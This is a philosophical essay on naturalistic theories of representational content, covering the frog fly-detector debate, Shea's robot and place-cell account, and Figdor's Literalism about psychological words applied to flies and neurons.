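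Some critics think that this makes contents too specific. Earlier frogs didn't benefit from eating an infected fly, or from a healthy fly with a crow standing next to it, so these critics ask whether the firing must represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Others ask why it doesn't represent food in the presence of oxygen and gravity, without which no frog would have benefited. Millikan replies to the second group that only conditions that vary with the representation can be part of its content. She could perhaps give a similar answer about infection, if infected flies set off the cell just as often as healthy ones.

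Paul Pietroski raised a different objection with an imaginary species, the kimu. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. The kimu with this mutation enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, these kimu would eagerly join them. Pietroski thinks that they see red and may know nothing about snorf. Millikan accepts that the state represents the absence of snorf, and argues that a state needn't represent the property that causes it.

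Karen Neander agrees with Pietroski about the kimu. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it has the function of *responding to*. Natural selection can favour a sensitivity only if some animals have it, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to food value. So the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. Her answer to Dretske's problem about the retina is that the visual system responded to spots on the retina as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. She adds that the contents her theory assigns fit the science of vision, which holds that the brain represents visible surfaces before invisible properties such as being edible.

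These contents give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| What the frog responds to | "Something small, dark and moving" | "Frog food" | "A fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small edible beetle | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| A pellet | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| An experimenter's hand | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The last row is a real case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs. So Neander's theory does leave room for error, although a healthy frog will rarely make one. (The mistaken state in this case is presumably deeper in the brain than the optic nerve, which the damage leaves alone.)

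### Can evolution choose between them?

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that the evolutionary function of a frog's fly detector can't settle whether it represents flies or small dark moving things. If the flies in a pond are exactly the small dark moving things in it, then snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other, and we can describe the detector's function either way. The standard reply is that natural selection does distinguish between properties that always occur together. Pumping hearts always thump, but selection favoured hearts for the pumping, because the thumping made no difference to survival.

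This reply works for hearts but not for frogs. Earlier frogs got food by responding to small dark moving things, so being small, dark and moving and being nutritious both made a difference. Neander gives the example of an antelope gene that changes the animal's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then graze on higher ground and is better fed. Natural selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, so its history doesn't single out one of them as the function. Each theory of content has to add a principle that selects one link in such a chain. Neander selects what the system can detect, and Millikan selects what its consumer needs. Nicholas Agar combines the two and says that the frog represents small, dark, moving food.

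*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve this problem, and says the problem has done much to make the whole project look hopeless. That conclusion seems too strong. Frogs' eyes respond to small dark moving things, and snapping helps a frog only when the thing is food. Both facts hold regardless of who is studying the frogs, but it is hard to say which one determines the content. One could let the answer depend on what we want to explain, and use Neander's contents to explain how frogs see and Millikan's to explain how they survive. But then the content would depend partly on our interests, as Frances Egan believes it does, and these theories were supposed to avoid that.

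### Shea's account

Shea agrees that a theory of content should fit what content explains, but he thinks these explanations depend on real properties of the system. He limits his account to states that are not beliefs and don't get their content from being conscious. He thinks such a state has content when a system performs a certain kind of task by using a relation between its internal states and the world.

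He calls the outcome of such a task a *task function*. The system has to produce the outcome robustly, which means in a range of circumstances and despite disturbances. There must also be a certain kind of reason why it produces that outcome. Someone may have designed the system to do so. Otherwise natural selection must have favoured the behaviour, or the system must have learned it from feedback, or it must have helped the organism to stay alive. When a monkey reaches for a grape, its arm moves differently each time, but it gets the grape. The grape feeds the monkey and encourages it to reach again, so getting the grape is the task function and the arm movements are only the means. (Shea sets design aside when he explains where content ultimately comes from, because designers already have minds. Learning from feedback could also give task functions to an artificial network.)

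The relation the system uses may be an *exploitable correlation*. An internal state must either raise the probability of some outside condition throughout a region or lower it throughout, and do so for a single reason. Suppose someone falls ill after eating meat with a green tinge caused by a bacterium. He then avoids leaves of the same green, which happen to contain an unrelated poison. He is right about the leaves only by luck, because the reason for the correlation in meat doesn't extend to plants.

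For a behaviour that evolved or was learned, the relevant region is the one where this happened. For the frog that was the pond, so moving it to the laboratory changes the information its cell carries but not the content of the cell's firing. If the firing meant food in the pond, it still means food among the pellets, and it is now false.

Shea illustrates his account with a simple robot that runs along a line and recharges its battery at one point on the line. A register *r* correlates with the robot's position. Another register, *t*, was set when the robot happened to find the charger, so it correlates with the charger's position. The robot computes δ = *t* − *r* and uses δ to control the speed and direction of its wheels. Suppose the charger is at 50 centimetres and the robot is at 20. Then δ is 30 and the robot moves forward. It slows down as δ shrinks and stops when δ reaches 0. If someone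 pushes it to 70, δ becomes −20 and it reverses.

If a fault makes *r* read 10 too high, the robot stops at 40, where *r* reads 50, and its battery runs out. It fails because *r* misrepresents its position, and the size of the error explains why it stops 10 centimetres short.

The registers correlate with other things too. If a lamp lights the workbench from one end, *r* correlates with the brightness at the robot's position. That correlation helps explain how the robot reaches the charger only if we add that brightness varies with position. For Shea, the content is fixed by the correlation that explains the robot's success most directly, without such an extra step. The same reasoning seems to favour Millikan's answer about the frog, because a correlation with small dark moving things explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that most of them are food.

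Shea accepts some indeterminacy. The register *t* might represent the location of a charger or of a place worth reaching, and since these are always the same place for the robot, he says there is no fact about which it represents. His account also doesn't require a consumer. This is an advantage in applying it to brains, whose pathways branch and loop back so much that it is hard to find one part that uses a given signal.

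### Maps inside the system

The relation can also be an *exploitable structural correspondence*. A street map corresponds structurally to a town because distances between marks on the map match distances between places. Such correspondences are easy to find, because any two collections of the same size can be matched so that some relation among the objects in one carries over to the other. Shea therefore also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relation between its internal states, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's task.

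His main example is the rat hippocampus, which contains *place cells* that fire when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another, so this relation corresponds to nearness in space. The cells' own positions in the brain don't matter. A rat that runs through sequences of these cells before it sets off could use the correspondence to choose a shorter route. Longer bee dances likewise correspond to more distant nectar, but bees don't use this relation among the dances. A bee follows one dance without comparing it with others, and benefits from that dance's correlation with a place.

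### Why mention content at all?

Shea accepts that one can always explain everything the robot does without mentioning content. The surroundings affect the sensors, the sensors affect the registers and the wheels, and the wheels move the robot. But this explanation would have to describe a different series of physical events for each starting point and each push. These series have little in common except that the robot ends up at the charger, and content explains why they all end there. The robot tracks its distance from the charger and moves to reduce it.

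History matters to the explanation because it determines what counts as success. Shea imagines two monkeys that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. One reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither is right or wrong, because neither has a past. The first monkey soon gets food by reaching, which reinforces the habit, while the other gets nothing. From then on, the first monkey makes an error if something throws off its aim.

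A sceptic could accept all of these facts and still ask why anyone should call the correlations "content". Shea replies that he is defining technical terms rather than analysing the everyday concept of representation, and argues that these terms pick out properties that help to explain behaviour. If he is right, "the register represents the robot's position" is strictly true in a technical sense, but this leaves open whether it is also true in the sense in which a person represents things.

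### Whose content is it?

Shea ascribes content to internal states, though the tasks belong to the whole system. According to *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013), a system's parts acquire new relations to things outside it when someone puts the system into an environment, and content is a property made up of such relations. Similarly, being on a border is a real property of a town, though the town can lose it if the border moves.

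His example is a machine that takes in two groups of shapes on a screen. Say the first group has 2 shapes with a total area of 10 square centimetres, and the second has 3 shapes with a total area of 14. The machine cuts each shape in the first group into 3 pieces and each shape in the second into 2, so each group yields 6 pieces. It then joins the pieces in pairs, one from each group, to make 6 shapes with a total area of 24 square centimetres. The machine has multiplied 2 by 3 and also added 10 to 14. It is an adder if a printer uses it to work out how much ink two patterns need, and a multiplier if a teacher uses it to show children how to multiply. What counts as a single vehicle also depends on the use, because the boundaries between shapes matter only for multiplication.

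So a part's content can depend on the whole and on how the whole fits into its surroundings. It is less clear whether a part keeps its content when someone takes it out. Suppose that a physiologist keeps a frog's retina alive in a dish, and a cell fires when a dark disc passes. On a theory like Neander's, one could say that the cell keeps its function, just as a heart in a jar still has the function of pumping, and that its firing still represents something. Shea's account gives less support to this, since the firing no longer helps to perform any task. On all of these theories, a cell that had formed by chance in the dish and had never been used for anything would represent nothing. A part could have content independently of the whole only if it had tasks of its own, as a white blood cell arguably does.

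McDowell, who thought that only the whole frog has literal content, could take this as support, since the eye's standard of success comes from the frog. But the border town example suggests that a part can really have a property that it owes to something larger. Shea's account also doesn't make the part a subject, since no part of the robot has to read *r*.

### Representations and relays

Some philosophers think that these theories still count too many things as representations. William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asks what a state does in virtue of having content. *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* (Knoll 2015) discusses this as the "job description challenge". Many of the states that scientists call representations seem to Ramsey to be mere relays, which are reliably activated by one thing and then activate another. He compares them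 to a rifle's firing pin, which is designed to move when someone pulls the trigger and so fire the bullet. A simple teleological theory would imply that the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this adds nothing to an explanation of how the rifle works. Ramsey is more sympathetic to internal maps and models, which a system can use in place of the things they represent.

Shea agrees about the rifle. Each event in it leads to the next, so explaining it in terms of content would only repeat the causal story. He says the same about Dretske's bacteria. But register *r* isn't a relay like these, since its effect on the wheels depends on *t*, and the same reading can move the robot forward or backward. The register is even a very small map, because its values have the same order as the positions on the line.

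The frog's fibre is harder to classify. If its firing only triggered a snap, it would be much like the pin. But frogs also turn and hop towards their prey, so they can reach the same food by different movements. This makes it more plausible that something in the frog represents food, though perhaps not a single fibre so close to the eye.

### Constancy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues that representation begins with *perceptual constancy*, the ability to perceive a feature of something as the same while its effect on the senses changes. For example, a door still looks rectangular as it swings open, although its image on the retina changes shape. Where this ability is absent, he thinks that biology can explain everything in terms of sensitivity and function, and that talk of accurate representation adds nothing.

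The convexity detector seems to fail this test. Its upper limit of three degrees corresponds to a width of about half a centimetre at a distance of 10 centimetres and about five centimetres at a metre. The cell therefore can't distinguish an insect within reach from something ten times as wide and ten times as far away. If frogs snap only at things that really are small, a later stage of processing must take distance into account, and Burge would look for representation there.

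Defenders of Shea's account can treat constancy as a kind of robustness, the ability to respond in the same way to the same distant thing through many patterns of stimulation. But robustness comes in degrees, so they have less reason than Burge to expect a sharp lower limit to representation.

Knoll would set the limit higher than Burge does. He argues that science can explain many processes in early perception as computations on states without content. Content becomes necessary when a process is *isotropic*, meaning that its conclusions could in principle be revised in light of anything else the mind represents. But he allows that a state may have content that plays no part in explaining a particular process. Even if biologists can explain a fibre's firing without content, the fibre may still have some. To rule that out, one would also have to show that no other good explanation needs to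 mention its content.

### Correlation and truth

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), object that correlation is never content, because a correlation can't be true or accurate as content can. They don't think adding a function is enough either. They accept that evolution can direct an animal's responses at something, as a frog's are at its prey, but think the animal can respond this way without representing anything as being the case. In their view, content arises only with language and other shared practices.

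None of the theories above says that correlation is enough for content, and function is supposed to make error possible. But Hutto and Myin can reply that a failing heart does its job badly without misrepresenting anything. That is a fair point about the heart, but the frog in the laboratory is different. Its cells and muscles all work perfectly, and it still gets no food because the relation between the cells' firing and the world has gone wrong.

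Even this may not be enough for misrepresentation. On a very humid day, healthy sweat glands fail to cool the body, but nobody thinks the sweat is false. The robot is a better case for content because its register can be wrong by a definite amount in a definite direction, and that error explains where the robot goes. The sweat has no comparable error. Hutto and Myin could still insist that a register can have a wrong value without making a false claim. If they mean that the register makes no assertion, Shea can agree, because his technical sense doesn't require one.

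### Has anyone observed a map in the brain?

A different challenge accepts a standard definition of structural representation and asks whether brains meet it. Some philosophers believe that the brain's representations are maps or models, and that these are physical components of its mechanisms. In that case, as Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, neuroscientists should be able to observe the physical structures that carry them. He adopts four conditions for such a structure:

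- Its structure resembles the structure of what it represents.
- This resemblance guides the system's actions towards that thing.
- It can do so even when the thing isn't acting on it, as a map of Tokyo helps someone in Buenos Aires to plan a trip.
- The system can detect when the representation is wrong.

A map resembles a territory only if each part of the map corresponds to one part of the territory, and one relation among the map's parts corresponds to one relation in the territory. A dot that stood for both Paris and Rome would violate the first requirement, and placing Rome north of Paris would violate the second. Facchin considers the activity of single neurons, neural maps, and *activation spaces*, in which each point is a possible pattern of activity across many neurons, and concludes that none of them satisfies the conditions. If he is right, the philosophers he criticizes would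 have to give up either representations or the claim that neuroscience explains the mind by describing mechanisms.

Place cells show why the first requirement is hard to meet. The same cell may fire at one location in one enclosure and at an unrelated location in another, like the dot that stands for two cities. A defender can answer that the cells form a different map in each enclosure, just as square B4 refers to a different area on each page of an atlas. Shea's account also requires only an approximate correspondence, as long as it helps with the task.

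Facchin largely leaves aside brain activity that occurs without an outside stimulus or task. This may exclude some relevant evidence, because a map that guides planning should be active when the places it represents are not affecting the senses. His argument also applies only to structural representations. He accepts that neuroscientists use other kinds, but he thinks these don't fit the claim about mechanisms. Even if he is right, a place cell might represent a location by correlating with it, without being part of a map.

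## Whether psychological words keep their meaning when applied to parts

Shea gives "represents" a technical meaning, but Carrie Figdor thinks that scientists usually don't need technical meanings. In her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she argues that words like "decide" and "prefer" refer to the same thing when biologists apply them to insects and neurons as when anyone applies them to people. She calls this view *Literalism*.

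### What Literalism does and does not claim

In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described a cell in the visual cortex as "preferring" a slit of light with a particular width and orientation. *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* (Figdor 2014) collects many such sentences from scientific journals, including some that say neurons habituate or that plants and fruit flies decide. In *The Problem*, Figdor says she is interested only in writing of this kind, not in popular science such as Richard Dawkins's "selfish genes".

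Literalism is a claim about what psychological words refer to in sentences such as "neurons predict". Figdor, in *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, says that these words are best read as "literal with sameness of reference across human and nonhuman domains". She doesn't claim that the sentences are true. Someone who says that whales are fish uses "fish" literally but is mistaken, and a scientist who writes that neurons predict may be making the same kind of mistake. Figdor even allows that humans might turn out to be the only things with psychological properties. That wouldn't refute literalism, because the scientists would still have been referring to the property that people have, and wrongly attributing it to other things.

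Literalism also doesn't imply that neurons have minds like ours. In *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* (2015), Schwitzgebel points out that Figdor doesn't think neurons feel delight when they get the stimuli they prefer. He suspects that people resist her view because they divide the world into things with minds and things without. In *Against the mind package view of minds* (2020), he attacks the underlying assumption that a thing has either the whole range of mental properties or none.

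If he is right, a neuron could have a preference without having feelings. But some mental properties may depend on others. One reader of Schwitzgebel's post gave the example of a dog that prefers hamburger but eats dog food because it believes its owner will punish it for stealing meat. The reader thought a preference is a state that combines with beliefs in this way, and that a neuron is too simple to have a preference. Figdor accepts that neurons might turn out to lack something that preferring requires, and objects only to settling the matter in advance by intuition.

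Figdor uses chemistry as her model for settling the question. Chemists replaced the old tests for acids and gold with better ones. They once identified gold by its look and weight and now identify it by its atomic structure, but Figdor thinks the word "gold" still refers to the same metal. She believes psychological words are now going through a similar change, in which human beings become one case among many instead of the standard for the others.

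### A model of simple choices

Figdor's main evidence is that a mathematical model of a human capacity can turn out to fit something else. In *The Evidence*, Figdor explains that a model consists of equations and a *construal*, which specifies what the modeller intends the symbols to stand for. One well-known pair of equations describes how populations of sharks and the fish they eat rise and fall together. Other researchers have applied the equations to foxes and rabbits, and to wages and jobs. Although researchers choose where to try the equations, whether they fit depends on the data.

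The *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed from experiments on people, covers quick choices between two options. Suppose that a volunteer watches a cloud of flickering dots and presses a key to say whether most of them are moving left or right. According to the model, she takes in a little evidence at each moment, some of it misleading, and adds it to a running total, *x*. If the total reaches an upper threshold, *a*, she chooses "right". If it reaches a lower threshold, −*a*, she chooses "left". At each step the total changes by this rule:

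*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *v* + noise

Here *v*, the *drift rate*, is the average amount of evidence per step, and the noise is a random number that averages zero.

Suppose the dots are moving right, *v* is 1, *a* is 5, and the total starts at 0. If the noise in the first four steps is +1, −3, +2 and +1, the total goes to 2, 0, 3 and then 5, and the volunteer correctly chooses "right". If the noise is instead −3, −2 and −3, the total goes to −2, −3 and then −5, and she wrongly chooses "left". The model adds a *non-decision time* for seeing the dots and moving a finger. If each step takes 50 milliseconds and the non-decision time is 300, she presses the key after 500 milliseconds in the first case and 450 in the second.

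Over many trials the model predicts how often she will be right and how long she will take. If the steps are very short, her chance of being right is 1/(1 + e^(−2*va*/*s*²)), where *s* measures the size of the noise. Her average decision time is (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With *s* set at 2, these formulas give the following results:

| Task | *v* | *a* | Correct choices | Average decision time |
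|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 5 | 92% | 4.2 units |
| Hard | 0.5 | 5 | 78% | 5.5 units |
| Easy, but hurried | 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.9 units |

A harder task makes a person slower and less accurate, and a lower threshold makes her faster but less accurate. To fit the model to a real person, a psychologist looks for the drift rate, threshold and non-decision time that best reproduce her mix of right and wrong answers and the spread of her response times.

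In 2014, DasGupta and colleagues fitted the model to fruit flies, in an experiment that Drayson (2020) describes in *Why I am not a Literalist*. The flies learned to choose between two concentrations of an odour, and the experimenters then made the concentrations more alike. The flies made more mistakes and took longer, as the model predicts for a harder task. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy.

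The same laboratory, led by Gero Miesenböck, then studied the fly's nerve cells. *A physical basis for the cognitive process of decision-making* (2018) reports that about 200 of them "collect evidence" as tiny changes in voltage. The changes build up until the voltage reaches a trigger point and the cell fires an impulse. *Subliminal decision-making*, from CNCB, the Oxford centre where Miesenböck works, explains that the mutant flies make too much of a potassium channel that steadies the voltage of these cells, so each new piece of information is less likely to change it.

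### Neurons that predict

Figdor's second example is the *temporal-difference model* of learning, which researchers developed for people and animals and later applied to neurons. In this model a learner keeps an estimate, *V*, of how much reward is on the way. At each moment it compares the estimate with what happens next:

error = reward now + *V*(next) − *V*(now)

It then adds a fraction of the error to *V*(now). (The full model also counts later rewards for slightly less.)

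In a simple example, a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. At first *V* is 0 when the light is on, so the juice produces an error of 1. If the monkey corrects half of each error, *V* rises to 0.5 after one trial, 0.75 after two, and so on towards 1. As *V* nears 1, the juice produces hardly any error. The error now comes when the light goes on, because the monkey couldn't have predicted the light. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is −1.

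In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and other neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error term. The neurons fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a monkey has learned that a light precedes the juice, they fire at the light instead, and if the juice fails to come, they briefly stop firing. Neuroscientists therefore write that these neurons signal prediction errors, and that other neurons anticipate rewards.

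### From the same model to the same property

Figdor reasons from these cases to the words. Set out in steps for the fruit fly, her argument runs:

1. The drift-diffusion model explains how people make simple choices, and in people its terms refer to decision-making.
2. The same model explains how fruit flies behave when they choose between odours.
3. If the same model explains the behaviour of two kinds of thing, its terms refer to the same properties in both.
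4. So "decision-making" refers to the same property in fruit flies as in people.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 3. Figdor supports this step by comparing it to a traditional argument for believing in other people's minds. In that argument, I reason that my behaviour is due to my mental states and that other people behave as I do. It would be strange if their behaviour had a different explanation, so they probably have mental states too. Figdor thinks that anyone who accepts this reasoning should accept hers, since the two differ only in who or what the "others" are.

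Her own example of wages and jobs is a problem for step 3. The equations for sharks and fish also fit wages and jobs, but nobody infers that wages eat jobs. The two cases share a pattern of rising and falling. Figdor can answer that economists never meant the symbols to stand for eating, whereas the scientists who study flies do mean theirs to stand for deciding. But then her argument depends heavily on the scientists' intentions and less on the fit of the equations.

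The argument also needs an extra step before it reaches parts, because a fruit fly is a whole animal. Suppose the voltage of a cell in the fly's brain follows the drift-diffusion rule. By step 3 the cell decides, but one could also say that the fly decides and that the rising voltage is a stage in its deciding. The philosopher Luke Roelofs asked Figdor whether being part of a larger thing that decides might disqualify the cell. Figdor thinks it doesn't, and she borrows an example from Elliott Sober, who noted that a planet rotates and so do the atomic nuclei inside it. An activity can occur in a whole and in its parts at once, even though no part of a planet is a planet.

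For the same reason, Figdor thinks the parts of a mind needn't be less clever than the whole. Smortchkova, in a review titled *Pieces of Mind*, agrees that decomposing a capacity needn't lead to ever simpler capacities, but thinks each case has to be settled separately. Rotation can appear at every level without causing a problem, but physicists explain an object's colour by the way it reflects light, not by the colour of its atoms. Deciding could be like rotation or like colour. Sober's example shows that a cell in a deciding fly *could* decide, but leaves open whether it does.

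### Telling a metaphor from a literal use

Figdor also argues by elimination. She rejects the nonsense view of Bennett and Hacker because she thinks mathematical models have changed the rules for using these words. That leaves two rivals, the *metaphor view* and the *technical view*. On the metaphor view, "the neuron prefers vertical lines" is figurative, like "the lawn is thirsty". On the technical view, the sentence can be literally true, but "prefers" refers to something other than the preferences people have.

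In a 2014 paper, Figdor looks for linguistic evidence against both. "The earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor because to pirouette is to turn as ballet dancers do, and the earth is not a dancer. But the earth and a dancer both literally rotate. If only people could literally prefer things, "prefer" would have to be more like "pirouette" than "rotate". Figdor looked up "prefer" in WordNet, a database that groups words by their senses. Its two most common senses are to like better and to choose, and neither is explicitly limited to people. Two rarer senses are explicitly limited to people, such as giving one creditor priority over another.

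She thinks this is typical of verbs. English has long chains of increasingly specific nouns, often 15 levels deep in WordNet, but chains of verbs rarely have more than four levels. Verbs near the top, like "move" and "want", carry little information about who or what moves or wants, so people can apply them to new subjects without changing what the verbs refer to.

A different test is useful against the technical view. When a word has changed its reference, using it once for both the old and new meanings often sounds like a pun, which linguists call a *zeugma*, as in "the child and the computer both had a cookie stored away". Figdor joins the claim that four-month-old babies prefer displays that look like human walking with the claim that a certain kind of neuron prefers inputs of a certain frequency, and finds no pun. She concludes that her opponents need another reason to think the reference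 has changed.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The absence of a pun doesn't show that a word refers to one thing. "The book is heavy but well argued" sounds fine, although the object is heavy and the text is well argued. The result also depends on the example. "The surgeon and the neuron she was recording from both preferred vertical stripes" sounds like a joke. Babies may pass the test because psychologists often measure a baby's preference by how long it looks at something, which is already close to a technical sense of "prefer". Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, notes that speakers' intuitions can differ even about whether two senses of a word are related.

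How scientists respond when challenged may be more revealing. A scientist who meant "prefers" as a metaphor should accept saying that it is *as if* the cell preferred vertical lines. One who meant it as a technical term should be able to replace it with a definition and lose nothing. One who meant it literally, in Figdor's sense, should treat discoveries about neurons as discoveries about preference itself, which might change what we think about preference in people.

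One commenter on Schwitzgebel's post predicted that the neuroscientists he knew would pass the technical test. If "prefers" caused trouble, they would drop it and show a graph of the cell's *tuning*, meaning how its firing rate varies with some feature of the stimulus, such as direction of motion. Figdor replied to the post that nobody naturally takes Hubel and Wiesel's description of their data as a metaphor. That seems right, but it doesn't count against the commenter, who didn't think it was a metaphor either.

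### Why the technical view is her strongest rival

In *The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor regards the technical view as the strongest competitor to her own. Its defenders can agree that scientists who apply psychological words to parts mean what they write, that what they write is often true, and that the words are changing. They deny only that the new uses refer to the same thing as the old ones. Figdor distinguishes two versions of this view.

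In one version, a word like "decides" refers to a pattern of behaviour when scientists apply it to flies, and to a genuine mental process when they apply it to people. Figdor objects that the same model fits both, so anyone who reads it in two ways needs a reason that doesn't already assume that flies have no mental processes. In the other version, flies and neurons have a weakened form of the human capacity. Dennett's half-beliefs may be an example. Figdor calls these forms "exsanguinated", or drained of blood, and asks what makes them weak. Mantis shrimp vision is very different from ours, but nobody thinks it is an inferior or partial kind of seeing.

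These replies work against people who rank the new referents below the old ones, but a technical term needn't imply such a ranking. "Work" in physics means something different from everyday work, not a lesser form of it. A neuron's tuning may likewise be a real property that is different from a voter's preference. One can also separate the two without a prejudice in favour of humans, because a graph of a cell's responses can describe its tuning completely, whereas a graph of which candidates a voter chose would leave out why she chose them and what might change her mind.

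Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, proposes a simpler alternative, that most of these uses just extend senses the words already had, some of which may be about behaviour. For example, people said that ash trees prefer moist soil long before scientists modelled neurons. If he is right, scientists may have neither introduced a new technical sense nor changed an old concept. Figdor could reply that "prefer" in its behavioural sense also applies to people, but that would make Literalism much less surprising.

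Smortchkova suspects that technical language entered even earlier, when psychologists applied their models to people. The "decision" in the drift-diffusion model is a running total that reaches a threshold, which is far from what most people mean by deciding to marry or to change jobs. When biologists apply the model to flies, they may be extending a word that already had a technical meaning. The word could then refer to the same thing in people and in fruit flies, but not to what "decide" refers to in everyday speech. This seems the most serious problem for Figdor, because it concerns only the first step of her argument and would remain even if she were right about everything she says about the flies.

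When a familiar word is given a technical sense, readers may go on drawing conclusions from the old meaning. If a neuroscientist defines "prefers" by a tuning curve, for example, readers may still infer that the cell can feel disappointed. Fischer (2020), in *Conceptual control*, treats how well competent speakers can reason with a new sense of a familiar word as an open question for experiment.

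### Drayson's objection from traffic

Drayson denies that fitting the same model shows that two things share a psychological property. Engineers can use models of flowing liquids to predict the movement of cars, because density and rate of flow are related in much the same way in both, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. Such a mathematical model leaves out most of the facts about what it describes, which is often why it can be extended to something new.

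She adds that psychologists already knew that people make decisions and built the drift-diffusion model on that assumption. The model was never evidence that people make decisions, so it isn't clear why its success with flies should be evidence that flies do.

Drayson also argues that there may be evidence against the claim that fruit flies literally make decisions. Psychologists also have models in which a person frames a problem, recalls the options, picks a strategy and uses it to compare them. Other models describe how particular areas of the primate brain carry out such steps. These models haven't been successfully applied to fruit flies, which lack the relevant brain structures or reasoning skills. Figdor thinks such models are too closely based on people. Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model also began with people, and that the models of memory and strategy could in principle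 fit a machine.

According to Drayson, Figdor concedes that if the model fitted a body of water, we would have some evidence that the water makes decisions, but also good scientific reasons to reject that conclusion. Such a case is realistic, since the drift-diffusion rule also describes a grain of pollen in a channel, jostled at random while a weak current pushes it towards one bank. In a wider channel, the grain takes longer to reach a bank and is more likely to reach the one the current pushes it towards. If other evidence can outweigh the model's fit here, it could also do so for a fly or a neuron. Drayson's examples still allow the intermediate view that a fly's choices have more in common with ours than a grain's path does, because the fly learned which odour to choose.

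Drayson also questions whether any concept is changing. Biologists who discover a new species of beetle learn that "beetle" applies to more things than they thought, but the word's meaning stays the same. "Decides" might be similar. Figdor says our old psychological concepts were centred on humans, but Drayson finds little sign of this in the philosophy of mind, where functionalists have long held that octopuses and hypothetical Martians could have the same mental states as people. Figdor answered Drayson, Machery and Schwitzgebel in *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (2020), and concluded that Literalism had come out stronger. Drayson's point about conceptual change doesn't threaten Literalism's claim about reference, which would be true even if "decides" had always applied to flies.

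### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, criticizes Figdor for taking it for granted that flies make decisions. He separates the question of whether a fly decides at all from the question of which processes its deciding involves. Figdor herself writes that the experiment on mutant flies "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". The experimenters assumed that flies do, and measured how the mutation affected the flies' speed and accuracy.

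He thinks an appeal to simplicity can't fill the gap. Imagine that everyone but one man has died, and that he lives among automata that look and behave like people. The man reasons that the simplest explanation of their behaviour is that they have minds like his, and he is wrong. Once someone seriously asks whether similar behaviour might have different causes, it isn't enough to answer that one cause would be simpler.

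In *Reply to Figdor* (2020), García Rodríguez reports Figdor's answer that her case rests mainly on scientific practice and that the comparison with other minds plays only a supporting role. He accepts that scientists who extend a model to flies may assume that the flies are doing something cognitive, because extending such a model involves that assumption. He objects to a philosopher who asks whether a psychological word really applies to flies and then appeals to people who assumed that it does.

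Scientists can sometimes test an assumption by seeing how well a model built on it fits the data. If nothing in the fly accumulated evidence, there would be less reason to expect it to respond more slowly as the odours became more alike. So the experiment supports the claim that something in the fly accumulates until it reaches a threshold. But defenders of the technical view believe that too, and the experiment doesn't settle whether "deciding" refers to this process in people.

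Scientific practice may also be too varied to settle the question. In *What is a decision*, Brembs (2024) recalls asking the neuroscientist John Krakauer whether starting to walk with one foot rather than the other is a decision. Krakauer said that it isn't, because "decisions happen for reasons". Brembs then describes male fruit flies that stop courting and freeze or flee when a shadow looms over them, but ignore the shadow once courtship is far enough along. The reasons seem plain, since the fly has more to lose by stopping late. A fly could therefore meet Krakauer's standard where a human footstep fails it, so a standard can be stricter than requiring only that a model fit without being biased towards humans.

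García Rodríguez allows that Literalism may be true, because a psychological word may apply to many things that share no common core, as "fruit" applies to apples and cucumbers. People would be typical deciders, flies less typical ones, and neurons perhaps less typical still, but all would literally decide. Figdor replied that this fits her view, though she wondered whether it brought back the weakened properties she had rejected. García Rodríguez says it doesn't, since a cucumber is an atypical fruit and not a lesser one. His proposal needs some limit on what counts as a decider, because if fitting the drift-diffusion model were enough, the grain of pollen would be an atypical decider too.

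### From "decides" to "represents"

Figdor's linguistic evidence applies easily to "represents". People say that maps, graphs and flags represent things, so the verb is not restricted to human subjects. Few would be tempted to call it a metaphor just because its subject is a neuron.

The argument from models doesn't carry over so well to representation. The drift-diffusion model describes how a total grows, and nothing in its equation requires the total to be about anything. A modeller who calls it "evidence that the dots are moving right" adds that content when interpreting the model. In the fly's cells the total is a voltage, and the model would fit just as well if the voltage were about nothing. Even calling the total "evidence" may imply only that it carries information, as smoke is evidence of fire without representing it. So a cell could literally accumulate evidence, and a fly could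 perhaps literally decide, even if nothing in either represented an odour.

"Predicts" is closer to "represents", because a prediction, like a representation, can be wrong. When the juice doesn't come, the estimate is 1 and the reward is 0. But this is a false prediction only if the estimate is about juice. Otherwise it is just a difference between two quantities, like the difference between the temperatures of two rooms. Showing that the estimate is about juice requires a theory of content. On Shea's theory, for example, the neurons' states would have to help the monkey get juice by correlating with it.

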